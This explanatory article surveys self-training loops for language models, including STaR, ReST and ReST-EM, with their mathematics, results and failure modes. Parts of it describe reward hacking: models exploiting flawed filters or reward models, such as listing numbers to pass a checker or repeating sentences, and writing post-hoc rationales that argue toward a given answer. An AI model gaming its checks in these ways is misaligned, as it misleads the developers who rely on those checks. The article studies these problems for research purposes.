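# Iterative self-training of language models on their own outputs, and overfitting to the training queries

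## What a self-training loop is

A self-training loop improves a language model by repeatedly training it on text it has written. For example, a developer gives a model 100 arithmetic problems, and a program checks its answers against an answer key and finds that 40 are correct. The developer trains the model on its own worked solutions to those 40 problems and discards the other 60 solutions. The retrained model then attempts all 100 problems again. If it gets 55 right, those 55 solutions become the next training set.

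Self-training is attractive mostly because it is cheaper than using expert-written training data, which *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes as expensive and scarce. The paper defines self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without continuous human supervision. The process can include outside parts, such as a program that checks answers, provided the cycle runs automatically once someone has started it. The arithmetic loop, in which the model writes every solution but the answer file comes from elsewhere, fits this definition.

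### The parts of the loop

Each arithmetic problem is a *query* (many papers say "prompt" or "problem"), an input that the model has to answer during training. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called *sampling*, and it means the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the pick is. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and a high one makes unlikely tokens more probable. Models often write out their reasoning, or *rationale*, before the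 final answer, and the sample then includes both.

The *filter* decides which samples go into training. In the arithmetic example, it is the answer file. For code, it is usually a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and check its output. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats generating and then filtering as the central mechanism of self-improvement. It also covers filtering by a majority vote among many samples or by the model's own judgement, neither of which needs a known answer. Another option is a reward model, a second model trained to score outputs. A *pseudo-label* is a model's answer that the developer treats as correct for lack of a true one.

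Filters make mistakes. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a solution that works out 9 × 5 as 50 but still ends with the correct answer, 45. A filter that checks only the last line accepts it. A *false positive* is a sample that passes the filter even though its answer or reasoning is wrong.

The retraining step is *fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model further on a chosen set of texts, adjusting its internal weights to make those texts more probable. A *round* is one full pass of sampling, checking and retraining, and the samples collected in a round are its *batch*. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "batch" often means the handful of examples used for a single weight update.) In each round, the developer can continue training from the latest model or go back to the original model every time (a *base restart*).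 The developer can also reuse the same queries in every round, or divide them up beforehand so that each round samples only from queries that no earlier round has used (a *fresh-query split*).

### Counting success over several attempts

*Pass@1* is ordinary accuracy, with one sampled answer per problem. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and it can be much higher than pass@1. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, on 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and produced at least one working program for 70.2% with 100 samples per problem.

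To estimate pass@k, they draw n samples for a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the probability that a random choice of k samples contains no correct one. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, pass@5 comes to 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. They average the estimate over all problems to get the reported figure.

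A problem contributes training data to a self-training loop only if at least one sample passes. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which a single Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A loop that draws one sample per problem will almost never collect a solution to the third, but drawing 100 gives it about a 39% chance of collecting at least one. The best temperature also depends on the number of samples. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied samples make it more likely that at least one passes.

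### Where the new information comes from

It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from its own output. Without a filter, it mostly can't. A model that fits a large set of its own unselected samples perfectly is the model that produced them. Selection is what breaks the circle. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to query x, and let F(x, y) be 1 if the filter accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The accepted samples then follow the distribution

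p(y|x) · F(x, y) / Σ p(y′|x) · F(x, y′),

with the sum running over all possible answers y′. If the model answers a query correctly one time in five and the filter is perfect, a model that fits the accepted samples exactly will answer that query correctly every time. Yet each accepted sample is something the old model could already write. Where the old model never succeeds, the sum is zero and there is nothing to train on. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about checkers in general: they cannot recover a good solution that is missing from the candidates.

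The model generates candidate answers, and the filter selects which ones to train on. The filter also determines how much information comes from outside the model. If it uses an answer file, each acceptance or rejection gives the model information it did not contain. If the model judges its own work, no information comes from outside, so a gain needs another explanation. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that models are often better at checking an answer than at producing one. A model can easily compute the probability it assigns to a given answer, but finding its most probable answer is computationally intractable in the worst case. Training the model on the answers it rates highest makes ordinary sampling more likely to produce them, a process the paper calls *sharpening*. The paper's guarantee for the version that uses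 filtered fine-tuning requires "coverage", meaning that the starting model must already give good answers a reasonable probability.

Self-checking can work. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model gained 10.0 points on one set of competition mathematics problems and 6.7 on another when it drew eight solutions per question and applied its strictest self-check. When the model drew fewer solutions, a strict check could leave too little to train on.

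Zhang's experiment gives a rough measure of how much the filter contributes. Zhang ran five rounds on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, always from the same starting model, which scored 80.5% on the test problems. With one random solution kept per problem and no filter, accuracy rose to 82.1% after the first round and then fell to 73.2%. This was the only run that ended below the starting score. Keeping every solution with the right final answer raised accuracy to 85.8% after five rounds. A stricter filter, which also recomputed the arithmetic and looked for contradictions between steps, raised it to 91.0%. The filter may not account for the whole difference, because in the first round the unfiltered run trained on 7,473 solutions and the answer-filtered run on 46,836. Zhang also capped the length of answers for a model designed to reason at length, so some of the gain in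 the filtered runs may come from learning to finish within the limit.

Researchers disagree about whether selection can produce abilities that the starting model lacked or only makes existing ones more reliable. The usual test is pass@k at large k. If the starting model matches the trained one when given many attempts, training has mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. The recent evidence is mixed, and it comes from a close relative of the loop, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, which the paper takes as proof that such training "does not expand" what a model can do. This is weak support for that claim, because the two fractions match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports the opposite result for a model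 that writes formal specifications for programs. The trained model stayed ahead at every k and reached 96.3%, against 85.7% for its starting model with 256 samples. It solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved, while the starting model solved only one that the trained model never did. The formula above does not rule this out, because it describes one training query at a time, and practice on solved problems can help the model solve a similar problem that it could almost never solve before.

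### Ancestry

Self-training goes back at least to a 1965 paper by Scudder on pattern-recognition machines. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) describe the classical algorithm in *Self-Training*. A developer trains a classifier on a small labeled set and uses it to predict labels for a large unlabeled one. The developer then adds the predictions above a confidence threshold to the training set as pseudo-labels, retrains the classifier, and repeats the process until no remaining predictions exceed the threshold. The threshold is necessary because retraining on predicted labels for every example at once leaves the classifier's performance unchanged. It is hard to set, since a low threshold admits wrong labels and a high one relies heavily on confidence scores that may be skewed.

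A language model that grades its own answers risks reinforcing its mistakes. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in image classifiers that train on their own predictions, a method called pseudo-labeling, in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. When an early mistake becomes a training label, the classifier grows more confident in it, which makes it harder to correct later. They call this *confirmation bias*. With 4,000 labeled images from a standard dataset, plain pseudo-labeling gave an error rate of 11.40%. Training on blends of image pairs, which discourages overconfidence, reduced it to 7.16%.

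A second ancestor is *expert iteration*, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced and tested on the board game Hex. A fast neural network, the apprentice, plays against itself to produce positions. A slow search program, the expert, looks many moves ahead in each position and picks a move. A new apprentice learns to imitate those moves and then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger too. The gap between apprentice and expert limits how much the apprentice can improve in one round, and how much of that improvement it achieves depends on how well it imitates the expert. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes expert iteration, along with DeepMind's AlphaZero, as a form of approximate policy iteration, in which a learner repeatedly finds a better way of acting and adopts it.

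In a language-model loop, drawing many samples and filtering them replaces the search. The filtered samples are better than a typical single answer, so the model can learn by imitating them. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), one of the first such loops, names expert iteration as its inspiration. The paper notes that, unlike in expert iteration, its "expert", a check against known answers, stays fixed while the model improves.

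### Between one round and continual resampling

The third precursor is *growing-batch* learning, which comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Training alternates between collecting a large set of samples from the latest model and learning from that fixed set. Lange, Gabel and Riedmiller discussed this setting in a 2012 chapter on batch reinforcement learning. *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes it as successive rounds, in each of which a fixed policy, or rule for choosing actions, collects a batch before any update. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied the scheme to language models, with the language model as the policy.

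Growing-batch training sits between two simpler arrangements. At one end, a developer samples once, filters once, fine-tunes once and stops. At the other is online reinforcement learning, which draws new samples from the updated model throughout training. The mathematics shows how close the two ends are. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The direction in which to change the weights, in order to raise the expected reward, is the average over fresh samples of

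F(x, y) · ∇ log p(y|x),

where ∇ log p(y|x) is the change in weights that makes answer y more probable. Wrong answers contribute zero, exactly as if a filter had removed them. At the start of a round, fine-tuning on the accepted samples therefore pushes the model the same way as online reinforcement learning would. As the round goes on, the model moves away from the version that wrote the batch, and the samples go stale. Online methods avoid most of this by resampling constantly, at considerable cost. A growing-batch loop accepts some staleness, and in return the developer can use each batch several times and inspect it before training on it.

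### Three different failures

A loop can go wrong in several ways that look alike from a distance.

*Query overfitting* is improvement on the training queries that does not carry over to unseen queries of the same kind. In the arithmetic example, the model might solve 95 of the 100 problems it trained on but only 45 of 100 new ones. The *train-test gap*, which is accuracy on the training queries minus accuracy on held-out ones, would be 50 percentage points.

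A model exploits a flawed filter when the filter accepts more and more of its answers but the answers do not improve. For example, if the checking program accepts any text that contains the right number, the model can learn to write long lists of numbers. Testing on new problems will not reveal this if the same program grades them, so someone has to apply a better check. Gulcehre and colleagues, who used a learned reward model as the filter, warn that the risk grows each time the loop collects a new batch of outputs.

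*Model collapse* is a progressive loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on model-generated data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which rare kinds of output begin to disappear, from a late stage, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original data. One cause is chance, since a rare output may not appear in a finite batch, and the next model then doesn't learn it. The paper's experiments concern indiscriminate training on generated text, so the results do not apply directly to a loop that filters its outputs. Even with a filter for correctness, though, a model that knows one common and one rare correct way to solve a problem can lose the rare one.

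Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight different definitions of model collapse across 28 publications, ranging from any rise in error to a complete loss of variety. Many of the best-known results assume that all earlier data is deleted and each new model trains only on its predecessor's output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) extends the concept to repeated fine-tuning of a pretrained model, the case considered here, in which the developer decides how much of the earlier data to keep.

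## The basic procedure: sample, check, retrain

STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner") is a simple, complete self-training loop, and many later methods change only one or two of its parts. Zelikman and colleagues ran it on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, because its weights and training code were public and it was large enough to write rationales worth learning from.

### One round of STaR

The developer needs a pretrained model, a large set of queries with known final answers, and a few worked examples that include rationales. Nobody has to write rationales for the large set. For CommonsenseQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, ten worked examples were enough to start on 9,741 training questions. A round then has five steps:

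1. The developer puts the worked examples in front of each query. This is *few-shot prompting*. Language models tend to continue a text in the pattern it has followed so far, so the model writes a rationale and then an answer.
2. The model writes one rationale and answer per query. It decodes *greedily*, which means taking the most probable token at every step instead of picking one at random.
3. A program compares the final answer with the known one and discards the sample if they differ. Nothing checks the rationale.
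4. The developer fine-tunes the original GPT-J on the surviving samples (a base restart, meant to avoid overfitting).
5. The fine-tuned model writes the next batch, and the process repeats until accuracy stops rising.

By default, the first round has 40 training steps, and each later round has 20% more than the one before. Round n therefore has 40 × 1.2ⁿ⁻¹ steps, or about 206 in round 10 and 7,912 in round 30. Each step updates the weights once, using eight sequences of text. Zelikman and colleagues found that training more slowly at the beginning helped the final model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they capped the number of steps at round 30 because training was taking too long.

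Those late rounds repeat the same material many times. In the GSM8K run without hints, the final model trained on roughly 1,870 solutions, covering about a quarter of the 7,473 training problems. At eight sequences per step, 7,912 steps use about 63,000 sequences. If each sequence held at least one solution, the model trained on each solution more than 30 times in a single round.

### Why discarding a wrong answer equals a reward of zero

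STaR looks like ordinary fine-tuning, but it approximates a reinforcement-learning objective. Let x be a query, y its known answer and r a rationale. The model first samples a rationale and then an answer that depends on it, so its overall chance of giving the known answer is

p(y|x) = Σ p(r|x) · p(y|x, r),

with the sum running over all possible rationales. Now give each sampled answer ŷ a reward of 1 if it matches y and 0 if it does not. The expected total reward over the training queries is

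J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ],

where E is the average over the model's random samples and 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In words, J is the number of training queries that the model can expect to get right.

To increase J, the developer needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change in the weights raises it fastest. Each average is a sum, over all possible outputs, of the output's probability times its reward. The reward for a given output does not depend on the weights, so only the probability changes. Since ∇p = p · ∇log p, the result is again an average over samples:

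∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(r̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ) ].

This is the formula given earlier for a reward of 1 or 0, with the rationale now part of the output, so deleting the wrong answers changes nothing, as before. A reward of zero does not directly make a wrong answer less likely. Its probability falls only when the probability of some other answer rises.

STaR departs from this formula in two ways. First, it uses greedy decoding, which replaces the average over many samples with a single output. This makes the estimate less noisy but biases it. If a model would solve a problem on 40% of random attempts but its greedy attempt fails, the problem contributes 0.4 to J, but STaR collects no sample from it. Second, STaR takes many training steps on each batch, so later steps use samples from an outdated version of the model. This may matter little with 40 steps, but the approximation is loose with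 7,912.

### The stall, and showing the answer

Failed queries add nothing to the training set, so the model can learn to solve them only by training on other queries. Zelikman and colleagues found that the model eventually stopped solving new training problems and stopped improving at that point.

Their remedy, *rationalization*, is to show the model the correct answer to each query it got wrong and ask for a rationale. In CommonsenseQA, the hint is the word "CORRECT" next to the right option. The program checks the final answer as before. If it matches, the program adds the rationale to the training set without the hint, as if the model had found the solution unaided.

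In terms of probability, the unaided model samples rationales from p(r|x), and the hint gives access to a different distribution, p(r|x, y). By Bayes' rule, the ideal form of that second distribution is

p(r|x, y) = p(r|x) · p(y|x, r) / p(y|x).

A developer could collect rare successes by sampling without a hint for a very long time and keeping only the rationales that reach the known answer. Rationalization, which gives the model the answer as a hint, takes less sampling but may not produce the same rationales. A model that can see the answer may write a rationale that it would almost never write otherwise, and that would not lead it to the answer without the hint.

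The benefit was clearest in addition, where GPT-J had to add two numbers of up to five digits, writing out each column and carry. Before training, it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples. Without rationalization, it was generally poor at sums of one length until it had mastered the length below. With rationalization, it learned several lengths at once, and accuracy on two-digit sums reached 32% after one round. The runs with rationalization started with 300 training steps instead of 40 and added 20 steps per round. Without rationalization, a 300-step first round made the model overfit to one-digit sums, which made up almost all of its training data.

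### What GPT-J gained

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting with rationales, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on final answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On addition problems, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without rationales. On CommonsenseQA, it came close to the 73.0% scored by GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger that was fine-tuned on final answers.

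These scores are now out of date. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions, and it scored 95.4% on GSM8K. The comparisons between methods are still informative, with some reservations. The CommonsenseQA figures are the best results from each run, measured on 1,221 development questions because the test answers are not public. Choosing the best result on the same questions used for the final score inflates that score somewhat, but probably not by enough to explain a 12.5-point lead over fine-tuning on answers.

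Keeping the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning, as well as during sampling, mattered about as much as the loop itself. The CommonsenseQA scores come from runs that did this. When Zelikman and colleagues left the examples out of fine-tuning, STaR's score without rationalization fell from 68.8% to 60.9%, barely above the 60.0% from training on answers alone. With rationalization, it fell only from 72.5% to 69.9%. Rationalization therefore added 9.0 points when the examples were left out, but only 3.7 when they were kept.

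Rationalization also seems to have eased the stall on CommonsenseQA. The final model trained on solutions to 69.7% of the training questions without rationalization, while with it the model solved 78.2% unaided and another 8.5% with hints. On GSM8K, hints added solutions to only 0.5% of the training problems, perhaps because a model given the final number must still write a calculation that reaches it. The 0.6-point gain on GSM8K is hardly evidence that rationalization helped, since it amounts to about eight of the 1,319 test problems and the run with rationalization also had ten more rounds.

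### Right answers with bad reasoning

STaR assumes that rationales that reach the right answer are better than those that don't, which is true on average but has many exceptions. One CommonsenseQA question describes a squirrel running up to its home and asks where a small dog is likely to be barking. The trained model wrote that the answer must be a place where a small dog would bark, added "Squirrels are not small dogs," and gave the correct answer, "tree". The sentence about squirrels is true but doesn't support that answer. The program that checks answers still accepts the sample, and the next model learns to imitate it.

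Multiple-choice questions make such accidents likely. With five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and simple tricks, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, raise this to about 30%. Suppose that a model reasons soundly on a share s of the queries and guesses on the rest, with probability g of guessing correctly. The share of accepted samples that are lucky guesses is then

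(1 − s) · g / (s + (1 − s) · g).

If a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and guesses right on 30% of the rest, 31% of the solutions that pass the filter have unsound reasoning. The share rises to 43% on true-or-false questions, where a guess is right half the time, and falls to about 1.5% if the answer is a number that a guess would hit 1% of the time. In the addition task, a mistake in the written working almost always produced a wrong sum, so the filter worked well. GSM8K also asks for numbers, but when GPT-J reached the right one in far fewer steps than the reference solution, its reasoning typically contained errors.

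Zelikman and colleagues tried to measure whether the rationales themselves improved. They took questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after training, and asked 20 crowdworkers to rank the rationales. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the untrained model's. They also preferred the trained model's rationales to ones written by people, but this is weak evidence of quality because the human-written collection was poor. One of its explanations, about rivers flowing through valleys, appeared more than 400 times.

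The paper lists guessing as an open problem, especially for questions with two possible answers. In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested that case by running two rounds of STaR with LLaMA 13B on true-or-false logic puzzles. Training on every rationale with the right answer brought no meaningful improvement. They then connected the model to a theorem prover, a program that works out which conclusions follow from given premises. Whenever the model began a formal step, the software let it write only a conclusion that the prover allowed. Training on all the correct answers from this setup raised accuracy on unseen puzzles from 72% to 80% after one round, but the model still sometimes abandoned the proof and guessed. When they kept only the answers that the prover had certified, accuracy reached 86%. The loop was the same in each case,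 so the plain version probably failed because its filter kept too many lucky guesses.

STaR has other limits that a better answer check would not remove. The starting model must already do better than chance, and GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin to improve this way even on addition. If a social bias helps the model pick the expected answers in a dataset, the loop will strengthen that bias. A sound rationale also may not describe how the model reached its answer, because the model could choose an answer first and then write a justification.

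### The case against rationalization

Rationalization makes justification after the fact more likely, because the model is given the answer before it writes its reasoning. In one of the paper's samples, the question is where the courthouse in an American town is likely to be, and "center of town" is marked as correct. The model wrote, "The capital city is the location of the capital of a state", and then answered "center of town". The sentence supports a different option, but the sample passes the filter because the model only had to copy the marked answer.

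Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested rationalization in preliminary experiments for ReST-EM, a later self-training loop from Google DeepMind. *Beyond Human Data* reports that rationalization substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning, though it gives no figures. ReST-EM omits rationalization and instead draws many random samples per query, 32 for each mathematics problem. Zelikman and colleagues had found that more random sampling also let in bad reasoning.

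Three years later, Lee and colleagues measured the effect of showing a model the answers while it writes its training solutions. They had Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason at length, solve 935 mathematics problems both with and without seeing the answer. When it saw the answer, it had to write reasoning that led there. They kept only solutions with correct final answers and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, practically the same as the original model, while the copy trained on solutions written with the answer scored 78.9%.

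The damaging solutions tended to state the answer early and then argue toward it. In 47.4% of them, the answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% of the unaided solutions. Lee and colleagues took the solutions that stated the answer early, deleted the line where it first appeared, and retrained the model. This recovered 83% of the accuracy lost by training on those solutions. Most of the harm came from the instruction to argue toward the answer. When the answer was visible but the instructions were neutral, the loss was about one point.

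That experiment is harsher than STaR, which shows the model the answer only for queries it has failed. Lee and colleagues also tested this milder version, adding hinted solutions for the failed problems to the solutions the model had found unaided. Qwen3-8B scored 91.2% with the hinted solutions and 95.2% without them. A weaker model improved from 79.6% to 90.7% with them and to 92.2% without them.

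These losses are consistent with the gain on CommonsenseQA. Lee and colleagues found no penalty on two multiple-choice tests, where the model selects an option and needs little derivation. GPT-J also failed far more of its training queries than a modern reasoning model does, so it had more to gain from seeing solutions to them. For a strong model on problems that require a derivation, the evidence favors leaving failed queries out of training over giving the model the answer so it can write a solution.

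An obvious fix is to show the model the answer but tell it to hide it, though the evidence for this is mixed. When Lee and colleagues told the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, the loss shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a similar instruction made the reasoning share fewer words with the answer but made the model's choice of tokens depend on the answer more. They measured this dependence by how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token. Models trained on this reasoning also did worse. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues used mathematics problems, while Peng and colleagues used queries from a public chatbot-comparison site, with whole written responses as the "answers".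 Peng and colleagues had more success when the model first wrote an abstract outline of the steps, without specific values, and then filled it in.

Rationalization is still used. *SkillFactory* (2025) gives a 7-billion-parameter model the correct answer to questions too hard for it, tells it never to mention the hint, and deletes any response containing the word "hint". This filter removes open references to the answer, but it cannot detect the hidden dependence that Peng and colleagues measured. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps STaR's rule of giving help only after a failure, and compares it with a version that always shows a worked rationale. The model trained with constant help did slightly better when given a correct rationale at test time, but worse when given none. With misleading rationales its score dropped to 20.4, apparently because it had learned to follow whatever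 rationale it saw.

### What later versions changed

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses wrong solutions, which STaR discards, to help train a second model, the *verifier*. In each of three rounds, it draws 16 samples per query and trains the generator, the model that writes solutions, only on the correct ones. It also saves the wrong ones and pairs them with correct solutions to the same problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on these pairs trains the verifier to assign more probability to the correct solution than to the wrong one, relative to a fixed reference model. At test time, the generator writes many candidate solutions and the verifier picks the one it scores highest.

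V-STaR improved test accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming over earlier self-improvement and verification methods. Part of its lead over STaR comes from extra computation at test time, since V-STaR chose among 64 candidates while the STaR-style model answered once. But V-STaR also beat majority voting among the same number of candidates on GSM8K, so the verifier had learned something useful from the failures. Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier inside the loop, to choose which correct solutions to train on, but found no substantial gain on the programming task they tested.

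Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, removed the need for questions with known answers. Their model reads ordinary web text and writes short hidden rationales after every token. The text that follows takes the place of the answer file. The reward for a rationale is

log p(next tokens | rationale) − log p̄(next tokens),

where p̄ is the average over several rationales written at the same point. A rationale therefore earns a positive reward if it predicts the following text better than the average one does. Training was more stable when they ignored negative rewards, which brings the method back to STaR's practice of learning only from successes. After this training, Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, improved from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA without any fine-tuning on either. The gains are modest, but neither dataset supplied training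 queries, so they cannot come from overfitting to those.

Writing a rationale after every token takes a lot of compute. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains the model in stages of increasing difficulty and uses reinforcement learning in the last stage. After this training, the model predicts the next token without writing hidden rationales.

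## How many rounds and how large a batch

STaR draws one answer per query in each round and may run for 30 rounds or more. With the same amount of sampling as 30 rounds, a developer could instead draw 30 answers per query from the starting model and train once. The total number of samples is the number of rounds times queries times samples per query, so for a fixed total, more rounds mean smaller batches. Smaller batches keep the training data closer to what the current model would write, but they require more switching between sampling and training.

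### ReST: several training passes per batch

Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), the growing-batch method of Gulcehre and colleagues, trains on each batch several times with an increasingly strict filter. They tested it on machine translation, so the queries are sentences to translate. The starting model has already learned from human translations. Each round then has two parts:

1. In the *Grow* step, the model writes many translations of each training sentence, and a reward model scores them. The developer adds the human translations to the batch so that the model doesn't drift too far from them.
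2. In each *Improve* step, the developer sets a reward threshold and fine-tunes the model on the translations that score above it. The next Improve step uses the same batch with a higher threshold.

With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the thresholds were 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and shorter schedules skipped the lower ones. Each increase leaves fewer but better translations. Because language models quickly overfit small datasets, each Improve step continues from the previous step's model with a lower learning rate. Sampling takes the most compute, and this schedule reuses each set of samples for several training steps.

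The thresholds start above the average reward of the current model's translations, so a model that perfectly imitates the translations that pass will have a higher average reward than before.

On the German-to-English dataset IWSLT 2014, the model generated 100 translations per sentence, or about 16 million per Grow step. The supervised starting model had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Training on the whole batch without a threshold raised this only to 71.9, while four Improve steps raised it to 77.8. A second Grow step followed by three Improve steps raised it to 83.1. On an in-house English-to-Chinese dataset, the second round added only 0.8 points.

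The second round on IWSLT also doubled the total number of samples to 32 million. No run drew all 32 million from the starting model, so the extra 5.3 points could come from sampling the updated model or from having more samples.

Gulcehre and colleagues also compared ReST with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard online reinforcement-learning method. With 24 million samples, PPO reached a reward of 71.6, about the same as ReST without a threshold. PPO's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. This suggests that PPO was exploiting the reward model. However, the comparison covers only one online method and one dataset, and later comparisons favor online training.

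### Human raters and the reward model

For each source sentence, human raters scored one translation from ReST and one from the supervised model on a scale of 0 to 6. Every version of ReST beat the supervised model, but the versions with the highest rewards did not always get the highest human scores. Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that a single Grow step was best by human scores, even though the reward kept rising with more steps. The 5.3-point increase in the second round is therefore poor evidence that the translations got better.

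The likely cause is the reward model. Its training data consisted mostly of good translations, and its scores for poor ones were erratic. Repeating a sentence sometimes raised a translation's reward. The reward model also became less reliable as the translation model drifted from its starting point, and each round moves it further. A version of ReST that penalized this drift received high human ratings.

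The average reward also reached the maximum possible when Gulcehre and colleagues took the model from the third Improve step and kept the best of 200 translations for each sentence. This was higher than the average reward for the human reference translations, and the reward model could not measure any further improvement.

They suggest retraining the reward model between rounds on human ratings of the latest model's samples, but they did not test this. If a loop uses a fixed, learned reward model, a developer should have people judge each round's output before starting the next.

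### ReST-EM as expectation-maximization

Singh and colleagues simplified ReST into ReST-EM, for queries whose answers are either right or wrong. With a reward of 0 or 1, every threshold between the two accepts the same samples, so each batch needs only one Improve step. ReST-EM also leaves out human-written solutions and starts training again from the original model in every round. "EM" stands for *expectation-maximization*, a statistical method for fitting a model when some relevant quantities are unknown.

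Let O = 1 mean that the model's answer is good. When the filter F(x, y) gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the chance of a good answer to query x is

p(O=1|x) = Σ p(y|x) · F(x, y),

with the sum running over all possible answers. The developer wants to raise the logarithm of this chance, but the sum covers far too many answers to compute. Expectation-maximization replaces it with a lower bound that is easier to work with. Take any probability distribution q(y|x) over answers. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

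log p(O=1|x) ≥ E_q[ log F(x, y) ] − KL(q‖p) = L(p, q).

Here E_q is the average over answers drawn from q. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the model's own distribution and is zero only when the two are the same. The method alternates between two steps, neither of which lowers L.

**The E-step** keeps the model fixed and chooses the best q. Since log 0 is minus infinity, q must give no probability to wrong answers. Among the distributions that satisfy this, the closest to the model is the distribution of accepted samples given earlier, which is the model's probability for each correct answer divided by its total probability of answering correctly. With this q, the bound L exactly equals log p(O=1|x). A developer can approximate the E-step by sampling from the model and deleting the wrong answers.

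**The M-step** keeps q fixed and changes the model's weights. Only one part of L depends on the weights, so the step amounts to maximizing

E_q[ log p(y|x) ],

which is ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted samples. If rewards can take other non-negative values, each sample's log-probability is multiplied by its reward, and the M-step becomes a weighted likelihood.

Suppose a model gives two correct solutions to a query with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. The E-step assigns the two solutions probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. A model that fits this distribution perfectly will always answer the query correctly, so a second round would change nothing. In practice, more rounds can help only because samples are finite, training is imperfect, and some queries yield no correct samples at first.

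ReST-EM departs slightly from exact expectation-maximization, which gives every solvable query the same total weight. Its loss omits the division that equalizes the weights, so a query the model solves 90% of the time counts nine times as much as one it solves 10% of the time. To reduce the imbalance, Singh and colleagues keep at most ten solutions per query. With 32 samples, the model produces about 29 correct solutions to the easier query and about three to the harder one, so the limit cuts the ratio from nine to roughly three.

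### What the guarantee assumes

If pₜ is the model at the start of round t and qₜ₊₁ is the distribution from that round's E-step, then

L(pₜ₊₁, qₜ₊₁) ≥ L(pₜ, qₜ₊₁) ≥ L(pₜ, qₜ).

The E-step picks the best q for the old model, which gives the second inequality, and the M-step then picks the best model for that q, which gives the first. Because the bound is exact after each E-step, the model's log-probability of passing the filter, averaged over the queries, never falls from one round to the next.

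This guarantee of steady improvement assumes that the E-step considers all possible answers and that fine-tuning finds weights at least as good as the old ones. Neither is certain in practice. If the model solves a query 0.5% of the time, 32 samples will contain no correct answer about 85% of the time. The query then drops out of the M-step, and nothing prevents the model from getting worse at it. The guarantee also covers only whether the filter accepts an answer, so a loop can satisfy it by producing more false positives.

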